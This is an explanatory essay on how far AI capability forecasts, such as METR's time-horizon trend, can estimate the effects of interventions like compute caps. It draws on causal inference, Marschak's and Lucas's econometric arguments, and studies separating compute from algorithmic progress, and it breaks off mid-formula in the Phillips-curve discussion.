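# Using forecasts of AI capabilities to estimate the effects of interventions

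## What a capability forecast says and what an intervention question asks

Forecasts of AI capabilities are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do at some future date. Most of them extend a past trend. A researcher measures successive models on a common scale, draws a line through the results and reads off the date at which the line reaches a level that matters, such as the ability to do tasks that take a skilled person a month. Policymakers and AI laboratories use these dates, but many of their decisions depend on how much an intervention, such as a limit on computing hardware or the loss of a training method, would change those dates.

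An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value instead of leaving it to arise as it did in the past. Its *causal effect* is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it, with everything the intervention doesn't affect held the same. Economists encountered the difference between forecasts and causal effects in the mid-twentieth century, when they tried to use statistical models of the economy to learn what untried policies would do. Much of the theory grew out of that attempt.

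### The time horizon and its trend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, maintains one of the best-known capability trends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure it tracks, the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

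To measure it, METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it lacks reliable times it falls back on estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task, six times under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's successes and failures go into a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises the method:

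P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a rises with the model's general ability, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50 percent where a − b·log t is zero, so the logarithm of the 50 percent horizon is a/b. For 80 percent reliability, a − b·log t has to reach about 1.39, so the logarithm of the horizon is (a − 1.39)/b. That horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent one.

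The resulting horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

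The trend is a second regression, this time across models. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon H against release date d:

log₂ H = α + d / T

where T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put T at about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. Extending the line means putting a later date into it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is some 91 times longer, or six and a half doublings, which at seven months each takes the line to early 2029. That fits the authors' own extrapolation, that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. With a doubling time of four months the same arithmetic gives mid-2027.

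*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, estimates the uncertainty in such dates in the usual way. It fits one line to frontier models since 2023 and another to those since 2019, extends both to a workday, a week, a month and a year of human labour, and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a band of crossing dates. The band captures variation in which models are in the sample, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks or about whether the line will stay straight. METR reports that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early part of such a curve produce very different ceilings. The data so far therefore favour an exponential but contain almost no information about where it might bend.

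In 2026 the most capable models became harder to measure. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. That was still the latest entry in the chart's update log at the start of September. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models above 16 hours from its fit for this reason, so its line ends before the newest systems.

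Noise in the human times is also a problem. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for it might lower frontier 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction. A 30 percent error is about half a doubling, which shifts a forecast date by only three to four months on the seven-month trend. The choice of domain matters much more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap of three to four years at the same growth rate.

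In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Equal steps on METR's chart need not represent equal amounts of progress, which makes it harder to estimate how much progress a given input produced.

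### The inputs behind the line

The only explanatory variable in the trend is the release date. Later models had longer horizons because their developers had changed several things, and the regression combines the effects of all these changes into one coefficient on the date. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools. These are traits of the finished models, which a regulator cannot set and a laboratory can set only indirectly.

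The inputs that someone could set have names of their own. *Training compute* is the computation, counted in arithmetic operations, that a developer uses to train a released model. *Experimental compute* is the computation that goes into research runs to find better methods. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, owing to better methods or data. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. *Effective compute* combines the two sources of improvement in a trained model:

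effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 56 percent of that growth and algorithmic efficiency for 44 percent. These shares do not by themselves show that progress would continue at 44 percent of its old speed if training compute were frozen.

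That conclusion assumes that efficiency would keep tripling every year after the freeze, which it might not. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so efficiency would grow more slowly if the freeze covered the machines they use for them. If the freeze limited only large training runs, a laboratory could use the idle hardware for more experiments, and efficiency might grow faster. The decomposition accurately describes the hypothetical past in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which would occur.

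### Forecasting, observing and setting

Let Y be the event that some released model has a month-long time horizon by the end of 2028, and let X be the size of the largest training run by then. A person interested in Y could ask any of these:

- What will happen? The answer is a plain forecast, P(Y).
- What will happen, given that X turns out to equal x? The answer is a *conditional forecast*, P(Y | X = x).
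- What would happen if someone set X to x? The answer is P(Y | do(X = x)).

The do() in the last expression is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. It means that someone set the value of X, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it.

A barometer shows why the distinction needs its own symbol. Say that air pressure is low on 20 percent of days, that a storm follows on 70 percent of low-pressure days and on 5 percent of the others, and that the barometer always reads correctly. The plain forecast of a storm is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18 percent. Someone who looks at the barometer and sees a low reading should raise this to 70 percent. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down to "low" should leave it at 18 percent, because the needle does nothing to the weather. In symbols, with L for the state of the air pressure:

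P(storm | reading = low) = Σ P(storm | L) · P(L | reading = low)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = Σ P(storm | L) · P(L)

The sums differ only in their weights, because an observed reading gives information about the pressure and a forced one does not. Pressure is a *confounder* here, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. No amount of additional data on readings and storms would bring the 70 percent down to 18, since 70 percent is the correct answer to the conditional question.

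More compute presumably makes models better, but the amount used is also evidence about other things that affect capabilities. If the largest training run of 2028 is smaller than expected, that might be because investors lost interest, or because a laboratory found a method that made a bigger run unnecessary. An observer would update on both possibilities, whereas a regulator who imposes the same run size by law learns about neither. A forecast conditional on a smaller run can therefore differ from the effect of imposing one, and in some cases the two even have opposite signs.

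A change that comes first may not be the cause of what follows. In Granger causality tests, one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) describes a model in which investors foresee prices. High future prices lead them to invest today, so investment would count as a cause of the prices under the test. Similarly, orders for AI chips could precede gains in capability because buyers expect those gains.

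Statisticians also express the intervention question in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each unit under study, whether a patient, a firm or a country, has one outcome that would occur with the treatment and one that would occur without it. The causal effect is the difference between them. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe the difference for a single unit. A randomised trial instead compares averages over two groups that differ only by chance and by the treatment. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and credits Donald Rubin with popularising it. The language of potential outcomes and the do() notation are equivalent. Heckman's earlier paper cites a proof by David Galles and Pearl that the potential-outcomes framework is formally equivalent to the causal models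 of econometrics.

A worldwide limit on compute affects a single unit, the world, so there is no control group. Heckman says that the statisticians Rubin and Paul Holland consider causal effects defined only where an experiment is possible. He thinks this conflates defining the counterfactual, which requires a theory of how outcomes come about, with estimating it from data. On his view, "the effect of a global compute cap on time horizons" is a meaningful quantity once someone writes down a model in which compute can vary while other things stay fixed. Whether any data could determine its value is a separate problem, called *identification*.

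### Marschak's tax

In 1953, the economist Jacob Marschak worked out how much a forecaster needs to know to answer different kinds of questions. Past regularities are enough if the arrangements that produced the data stay the same. For example, a forecaster can predict that sales will rise in December without understanding why. According to Heckman's 1999 account of the argument, an analyst can predict the effect of a policy that has been in force before by looking up what happened last time and adjusting for other circumstances that have changed. To predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried, the analyst needs to know the *structure*, meaning the relationships that produced the data and will still hold under the new policy.

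Marschak's example was a tax on a good that had never been taxed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose buyers want 90 − 4p units at price p, and sellers offer 5p. The market settles at a price of 10 and sales of 50. A forecaster who has seen only those figures will predict sales of 50 and be right every year as long as nothing changes. If the government then adds a 25 percent tax, buyers pay 1.25 times what sellers receive, and solving the two equations again gives sales of 45.

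But suppose buyers had wanted 60 − p units instead. The market would still have settled at a price of 10 and sales of 50, so the past sales and the forecast would have been the same. The tax, however, would have cut sales only to 48. The government cannot tell from past sales which of these markets it is dealing with. It needs to see how buyers respond when the price changes for reasons unrelated to demand, for instance when a run of bad harvests pushes it up.

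Knowing the structure is still not enough. Heckman stresses that Marschak's solution works because a tax affects buyers exactly as a price rise does, and prices have risen before. If a new policy has no such link to anything that varied in the past, the data cannot show its effects, however good the model is. The link can also fail when the policy moves a variable outside the observed range, unless the analyst is willing to assume that the relationship keeps the same shape there.

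Using METR's trend to predict the effect of a *compute cap*, a limit on the operations an actor may use or the hardware it may own, is roughly like using past sales to predict the effect of the tax. The trend comes from years in which developers could buy as many chips as they could find and pay for. Training compute did vary between models in those years, which provides some evidence about its effect. It is much less clear whether developers would respond to a legal ceiling as they did to a tight budget. People adapt to a new policy, and Robert Lucas later based a famous critique of using econometric models to evaluate policies on this point.

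Few economists dispute that a structure must stay invariant if it is to predict the results of an untried programme. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in a survey of the field, still cite Marschak for this condition. Even Christopher Sims, the best-known critic of the "incredible" assumptions in large structural models, accepted a weaker form of it. Sims (1986) argued that forecasting models can be used for policy analysis, but only if the analyst adds identifying assumptions, all of uncertain validity. He defended his own models on the grounds that they let an analyst measure that uncertainty.

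Marschak also observed that many decisions require only some combination of the structural quantities, and that this combination may be far easier to estimate than each quantity separately. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. For example, a government that wants to know how a price rise would affect consumers needs the demand curve but not the supply curve. For a compute cap, the useful number might be a single *elasticity*, the percentage change in the time horizon from a one percent change in compute, with researchers free to adjust as they would under the cap. Estimating the cap's effect would then not require a full account of how laboratories hire people and divide up their machines.

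### When a forecast is enough

Forecasts can still be useful for decisions. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that economists focused so much on causal questions that they overlooked a large class of decisions that require only prediction. It compares someone facing a drought, who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, with someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The first person needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a good forecast.

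Their formula separates the two. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action. Calculating it requires knowing Y, such as whether it will rain when the action is carrying an umbrella. The second term is the value the action has through changing Y, and it contains the causal effect, ∂Y/∂X₀. This term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain. A rain dance doesn't keep anyone dry, so its first term is zero if the dance costs nothing.

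Kleinberg and colleagues tried the idea on hip and knee replacements for older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. Using insurance claims from before the surgery, they predicted who would die 1 to 12 months afterwards. They then simulated giving the riskiest 10 percent's operations to eligible patients at lower risk. In the simulation, the health programme avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected 158 million dollars a year, but it also postponed operations for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. The model could be wrong about why patients died as long as it ranked their risk well.

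Deciding when to build safeguards is an AI decision of the umbrella kind. Suppose a laboratory's best model has an 8-hour horizon, and the laboratory wants stronger protection against theft of the model before the horizon reaches 40 hours. The protection takes a year to build. Forty hours is 2.3 doublings away, which means about 16 months if the doubling time is seven months and about 9 if it is four. On the slower trend, the laboratory can wait about four months before starting work. On the faster one, it is already about three months late. To decide when to start, the laboratory needs to know which trend holds, but not whether chips or algorithms are driving it.

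Whether to cap compute is a rain-dance decision. A cap imposes direct losses on developers and on everyone who would have used their models, and its supporters want it to change Y. The case for it therefore rests on ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the cap on Y, which a line fitted to release dates does not estimate. A forecast still helps the regulator judge how urgent the matter is and how much a year of delay would be worth.

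Most real decisions depend on the pace of AI progress and also affect it to some degree. A laboratory that buys better locks barely changes that pace. But if it moves a large share of its experimental compute and its best researchers onto safeguards, it also slows its own search for better methods. To choose well, it then needs an estimate of that slowdown as well as the forecast.

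## Why past trends do not reveal the effect of compute

To predict how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, a regulator needs to know how much of METR's trend was due to compute. Training compute rose steadily while algorithms, data and engineering also improved, so past models provide little evidence of how much each contributed.

### Two unknowns and one slope

Let Y be a measure of capability such as the time horizon, C the training compute of the leading model, and t the date in years. A simple model of progress is

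log Y = a + b log C + g t

Here b is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute, and g is the yearly growth that would continue if compute stood still. Suppose that compute also grew in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so that log C = c + k t. Substituting this into the first equation gives

log Y = (a + bc) + (bk + g) t

A plot of capability against time gives the slope bk + g, and a plot of compute against time gives k. Together they do not identify b or g separately, because any value of b fits the data equally well if g changes to keep bk + g the same.

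With logarithms to base 2, the coefficients count doublings. A doubling time of seven months means 12/7, or about 1.71, doublings of the horizon a year. For compute, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, cite an estimate that training budgets have doubled roughly every six months since the start of deep learning. That is fourfold growth a year, so k is 2. All we learn from the past is then that 2b + g = 1.71. Here are three ways to satisfy that equation, with what each implies if the growth of compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year, or stops:

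| Source of past progress | b | g | Past doubling time | Doubling time if compute grows 2x a year | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.86 | 0 | 7 months | 14 months | never doubles |
| Half compute, half time | 0.43 | 0.86 | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| Time alone | 0 | 1.71 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |

"Time" stands for everything that improves steadily regardless of compute. All three models fit the past equally well and make the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Their forecasts differ only if an intervention changes that growth. OpenAI's o3 was about six and a half doublings short of a month-long horizon in April 2025. If the growth of compute had halved then, the horizon would reach a month in early 2029 if time alone drives progress, and in late 2032 if compute alone does. Further AI models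 that fall on the same two straight lines would make the estimate of the slope more precise but would not narrow the gap between these dates.

Some laboratories train models with more or less compute than the trend for their release date, and a regression can estimate b only from these departures. The smaller the departures are, the less precise the estimate. If the release date accounts for 95 percent of the variation in log compute, the standard error of b is about four and a half times what it would be if compute were unrelated to the date.

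More data would eventually make the estimate precise, but the estimate would still depend on why a laboratory departed from the trend.

### Estimating algorithmic progress from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate compute from algorithms in this way. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They measured performance by the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

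They started from a *scaling law*, an equation fitted to training experiments that relates loss to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data D. They then let the efficiency with which models use each input grow exponentially with the date:

L = A / (N e^(pt))^α + B / (D e^(qt))^β

The exponents α and β measure how fast the loss falls as models and datasets get larger. The parameters p and q are rates of algorithmic progress. If q is 0.7, for example, a year of better methods lowers the loss as much as doubling the dataset would. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so p and q together determine how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss decreases.

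Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate implies that efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms had the same effect from 2014 to 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. By this estimate, it supplied slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

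The fit shows signs of the problem in the table. Neither of the two yearly terms, one for parameters and one for data, differed significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, a high value for one term came with a low value for the other, and only their combined effect was reliably positive. They also list as a limitation that larger scale and better algorithms tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

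Predictive accuracy does not help much in choosing between the candidate equations. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 of them by repeatedly fitting each one with some data left out and predicting the missing results. Their preferred equation predicted the held-out data with an R² of about 0.91, but several others did almost exactly as well. Across the ten best, the 95 percent interval for the halving time was 1.5 to 17.6 months.

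### When laboratories choose their own compute

The equation also makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how differences between laboratories affect the estimate. If laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in small trial runs, then the unobserved quality of the algorithms is correlated with the amount of compute. The regression will then attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

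To get a clean result, Whitfill drops the term for parameters and adds the unobserved quality ε, which varies between laboratories within a year. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − γ t − βε

The coefficient γ is how much the log of the loss falls in a year with the dataset held fixed. The rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β, the yearly growth in data that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. Someone who can't observe ε estimates the equation without it.

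Let s be the covariance between ln D and ε, m the yearly growth of ln D, and V the variance of ln D around its time trend. Whitfill's proof shows that in a large sample the estimates settle at

estimated β = β (1 + s/V)

estimated γ = γ − β m s/V

His theorem concerns the ratio of the two. If datasets have grown over time, β and γ are positive, and s is greater than −V, then the error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress has the opposite sign to s. When laboratories with better algorithms use more data than the trend predicts, s is positive, so the regression overstates the effect of data and understates algorithmic progress. When they use less, s is negative and the regression overstates algorithmic progress.

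V appears in the denominators, so a given amount of selection causes more bias the more closely datasets follow the time trend. A biased decomposition can go unnoticed because the errors in the estimates of β and γ cancel exactly when we add m times the estimated β to the estimated γ. The sum is still the overall trend, βm + γ, the counterpart of bk + g above. A researcher could therefore forecast the loss correctly year after year with a badly wrong estimate of β, and the mistake would matter only once someone changed the growth of the dataset.

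It is unclear whether s is positive or negative, and Whitfill gives an argument for each. Firms that are good at assembling large datasets are probably good at algorithms too, which would make s positive. But a firm whose algorithms are far ahead can release the leading model without training on a massive dataset, and it has no reason to use more data if it only cares about leading, which would make s negative.

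Revenue is another reason to expect a positive correlation between compute and capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which raises capability again. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI firms. A laboratory that finds a better method this year can afford a larger training run next year, so part of the correlation comes from capability's effect on compute.

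### How large the bias might be

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence on the size of the bias. There is no selection in controlled training experiments, where the algorithm stays the same and only the scale changes. Two studies of such experiments estimate β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04 from published models. Since the rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would divide the estimated rate by about nine.

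He calls this a first-pass estimate and warns that the studies could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that it came from the scale of the models in their data. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations. Two published scaling laws, one from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and one from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, have very different exponents but similar slopes over much of that range, so it is hard to tell them apart with these data. Ho and colleagues' model implies that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, close to the −0.048 in Kaplan's law. The experimental estimates thus differ from one another, and the gap looks large partly because Whitfill compares the observational estimate with the steeper law.

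His own formulas also suggest that selection can't account for the whole gap. The factor of nine leaves γ at its estimated value of 0.036, but selection would have distorted γ as well. Only the sum βm + γ is not distorted, and it equals 0.04m + 0.036 under the published estimates. If the true β were 0.37, the true γ would have to be 0.036 − 0.33m, which is negative once datasets grow by more than about 12 percent a year. Language-model datasets grew far faster than that, so within this simplified equation, attributing the entire gap to selection would imply that algorithms had been getting worse.

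Whitfill also ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set β to 0.37 and true algorithmic progress to 45 percent a year, then generated artificial losses with varying correlations between quality and dataset size. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at 16.5 percent a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93 percent, about what Ho and colleagues' estimates imply for data efficiency. The exact figures depend on how much he let quality vary between laboratories, and he says not to take them too seriously. Still, a moderate correlation can double an estimate or cut it by almost two-thirds. By the same formulas, the estimated β in the −0.5 case falls only from 0.37 to about 0.28, so selection of this strength would not produce a coefficient near 0.04.

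Anson Ho, first author on the original estimate, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter. He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, because different methods and individual cases support this. His best guess, which also covers better data and the later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Across the studies he reviewed, the error bars ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

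For selection to matter, laboratories must differ in quality, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found large differences between them. The paper covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It regresses their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning against log compute, with separate terms for the release period and the developer. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times the 10th. Part of that spread must be noise in the test scores and compute figures, but it's hard to believe that all of it is.

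The developer terms remove any advantage that a firm has throughout the period, but not differences between one firm's models, which could still be correlated with compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the top-scoring model at the end of the sample, with nearly 5,000 times the estimated compute of the top model at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Yet it scored well below what the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of that size. Its training recipe may have been inefficient, which would be negative selection, or extra compute may improve scores less at that scale. The second explanation has some support, since the coefficient on compute was 0.47 among the larger models of major developers and 1.10 among the smaller ones, though each estimate rests on only 61 models.

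How developers chose which models to make large affects how far one can trust the main result of Mertens and colleagues, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if the growth of compute slows. That follows if the coefficient on compute is a causal effect at the scale in question. If the coefficient partly reflects developers' choices, the share could still describe the past accurately, but predictions of the slowdown based on it could be wrong.

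Poor data make the effect of compute even harder to estimate. Developers of the largest proprietary models rarely publish how much compute they used, so Mertens and colleagues rely on outside estimates for several of them, although their main findings hold when these models are excluded. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute figures for models since 2024 as generally uncertain. Random errors in log compute bias the estimate of b towards zero, so the estimated time trend includes some of the effect of compute. This makes algorithms look more important than they are, and this bias is largest when V is small.

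### Comparisons within model families

A researcher can compare only models that differ mainly in compute. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained with the same algorithms and data. The quality of the algorithms and data hardly varies within a family, so it can't be correlated with scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach. They first put 179 models on a common capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

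capability = slope × ln(compute) + quality

and estimated the slope within three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168. With that in hand, they calculated the quality of every other model from its capability and compute, and tracked how quality rose over time among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 points a year. Dividing by the slope and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year.

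When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead estimated the slope from all models with known compute, they got 0.22, and their estimate of algorithmic progress fell to 2.7 times a year. They expected this slope to be too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes the effect of better algorithms, which leads to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. They report the figure anyway because it is based on many more models.

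One way to address this is a regression on both compute and release date, in which the date can account for the general improvement in algorithms. This gave an estimate of about 20 times a year, well above the family-based figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust this result too, because compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Negative selection of the kind Whitfill describes would also push the estimate upwards.

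The family comparisons also have weaknesses. The Llama 2 models imply progress of 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20 times, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Including the uncertainty in each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The method also assumes that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every scale, and applies a slope measured on a few of Meta's models to every other developer's models.

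These rates of progress differ widely, but the slopes behind them imply more similar effects of compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year on the same scale. Suppose that growth in compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year. Capability would then rise 28 percent more slowly with the all-model slope of 0.22, 21 percent more slowly with the family average of 0.168, and 15 percent more slowly with a slope of 0.12, which both the Llama 3.1 family and the regression with a date term imply. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more because calculating them involves dividing by the slope and then taking an exponential, which magnifies small differences. A range of 15 to 28 percent would be quite informative for a regulator.

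Estimating the effect of compute from past trends assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If so, part of the apparently steady gain from better methods occurred because compute was rising. Having less compute for experiments would also slow the search for new methods.

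In the first equation, g would then depend on k. Suppose that g = g₀ + hk, where hk is the gain in efficiency that comes from growing compute. Total progress becomes (b + h)k + g₀, so a change in k has an effect proportional to b + h. Comparing models within a family estimates b alone, because they all use the same methods. Even a perfect estimate of b could therefore understate how much a slowdown in compute would matter. If h is large enough, the "compute alone" row of the table is correct even though better algorithms produced much of the progress.

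### What would separate compute from algorithms

Whitfill considers selection a problem for almost all attempts to infer algorithmic progress from observational data. He names two possible remedies, an instrumental variable and random assignment.

An *instrument* is something that changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Bad harvests play this role in Marschak's tax problem. For AI, an instrument Z would have to move a laboratory's compute away from its trend while having no connection to the quality of its algorithms. It would also have to affect capability only by way of compute. After removing time trends from all the variables, a researcher could then calculate

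b = Cov(log Y, Z) / Cov(log C, Z)

Suppose a warehouse fire delays chip deliveries to some laboratories but not others. A year later, the affected laboratories have trained their models on half as much compute as the rest, and those models' time horizons are 25 percent shorter. The affected laboratories are one doubling behind on compute and about 0.42 doublings behind on the horizon, so the elasticity is about 0.42. This would support the middle row of the table.

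The argument fails if the chip supplier sent its remaining stock to the customers it considered most promising, since the delay would then be related to the laboratories' quality. It also fails if the affected laboratories lost their best researchers to rivals with more machines, unless a regulator's policy would cause the same loss. A fire that delayed every laboratory equally would also be of little help, because it would produce a single bend in the trend that other events that year could also have caused.

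What the ratio measures depends on which machines arrive late. If the delay affects only the final training runs, the ratio measures b. If the delay also slows research for long enough, the ratio includes some of h, because the affected laboratories will have found fewer improvements of their own. An estimate for a policy that would restrict compute for both final training runs and research should include both b and h.

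Assigning compute budgets at random would remove the worry about hidden quality, because a laboratory's budget would no longer be related to how good it is. Scaling experiments already come close to this for a single recipe. A developer trains the same kind of model at many sizes and observes how performance changes, which gives b for that recipe at sizes the developer can afford to repeat. To capture h as well, an experimenter would have to assign budgets at random to whole research teams and wait long enough to see whether they discover better methods.

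## The Lucas critique and its limits

Even a good instrument measures only the effect of compute under the rules of the time. The laboratories in the warehouse-fire example lost some chips for a few months and expected more to arrive. A laboratory under a permanent legal limit would plan differently, so an elasticity that is correct for the fire could be wrong for the limit. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas on the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies.

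### Parameters that depend on the policy

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as an equation for the next period's state of the economy:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the current state, x stands for policy variables such as tax rates, and ε for random shocks. Economists estimated the parameters in θ, such as the share of extra income that households spend, from past data. To evaluate a policy, they kept θ fixed, changed the path of x and compared the results.

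Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. He describes the government's behaviour with a second equation,

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

where λ describes the policy rule and η covers random departures from it. People who understand the rule take it into account, so θ is really a function, θ(λ). A new rule therefore changes the path of x and also changes θ. The standard method allowed only for the change in x. It would be safe only if θ consisted of *policy-invariant parameters*, numbers that keep their values when the policy changes.

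The mistake can be large. An investment tax credit refunds part of the cost of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms expected every change to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to disappear will hurry to buy equipment while it lasts. In Lucas's simplified model, a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one raises the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit. If firms expect the credit to be gone by the next year, the ratio is about seven. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas offers them only as orders of magnitude.

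Lucas accepted the same models as forecasting tools and praised their record. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often and by shifting an equation up or down after a run of errors in one direction. Lucas treats this practice as if the models' parameters, θ, drifted a little at random each period. The next quarter's forecast can then be very good even though the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unbounded. AI forecasters make a similar adjustment when they replace METR's seven-month doubling time with a faster one fitted to AI models since 2024. The newer trend may well predict next year's AI models better, but that doesn't make it better for predicting the effects of a compute cap.

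Lucas argues that θ does not change slowly enough for the old estimates to remain usable for a year or two after a new policy. If a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, for example, people keep up their usual spending out of a smaller after-tax income, so the share of that income they spend rises immediately.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Most major forecasting models implied that a government could get permanently higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model economy in which output does tend to be high when inflation is high, but permanently higher inflation does not permanently raise output.

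In this economy, suppliers see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether buyers want more of that good or whether all prices are going up. They produce more in the first case and would change nothing in the second, so they compromise according to past experience. Averaging over all suppliers gives

output gap = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

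s = c × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

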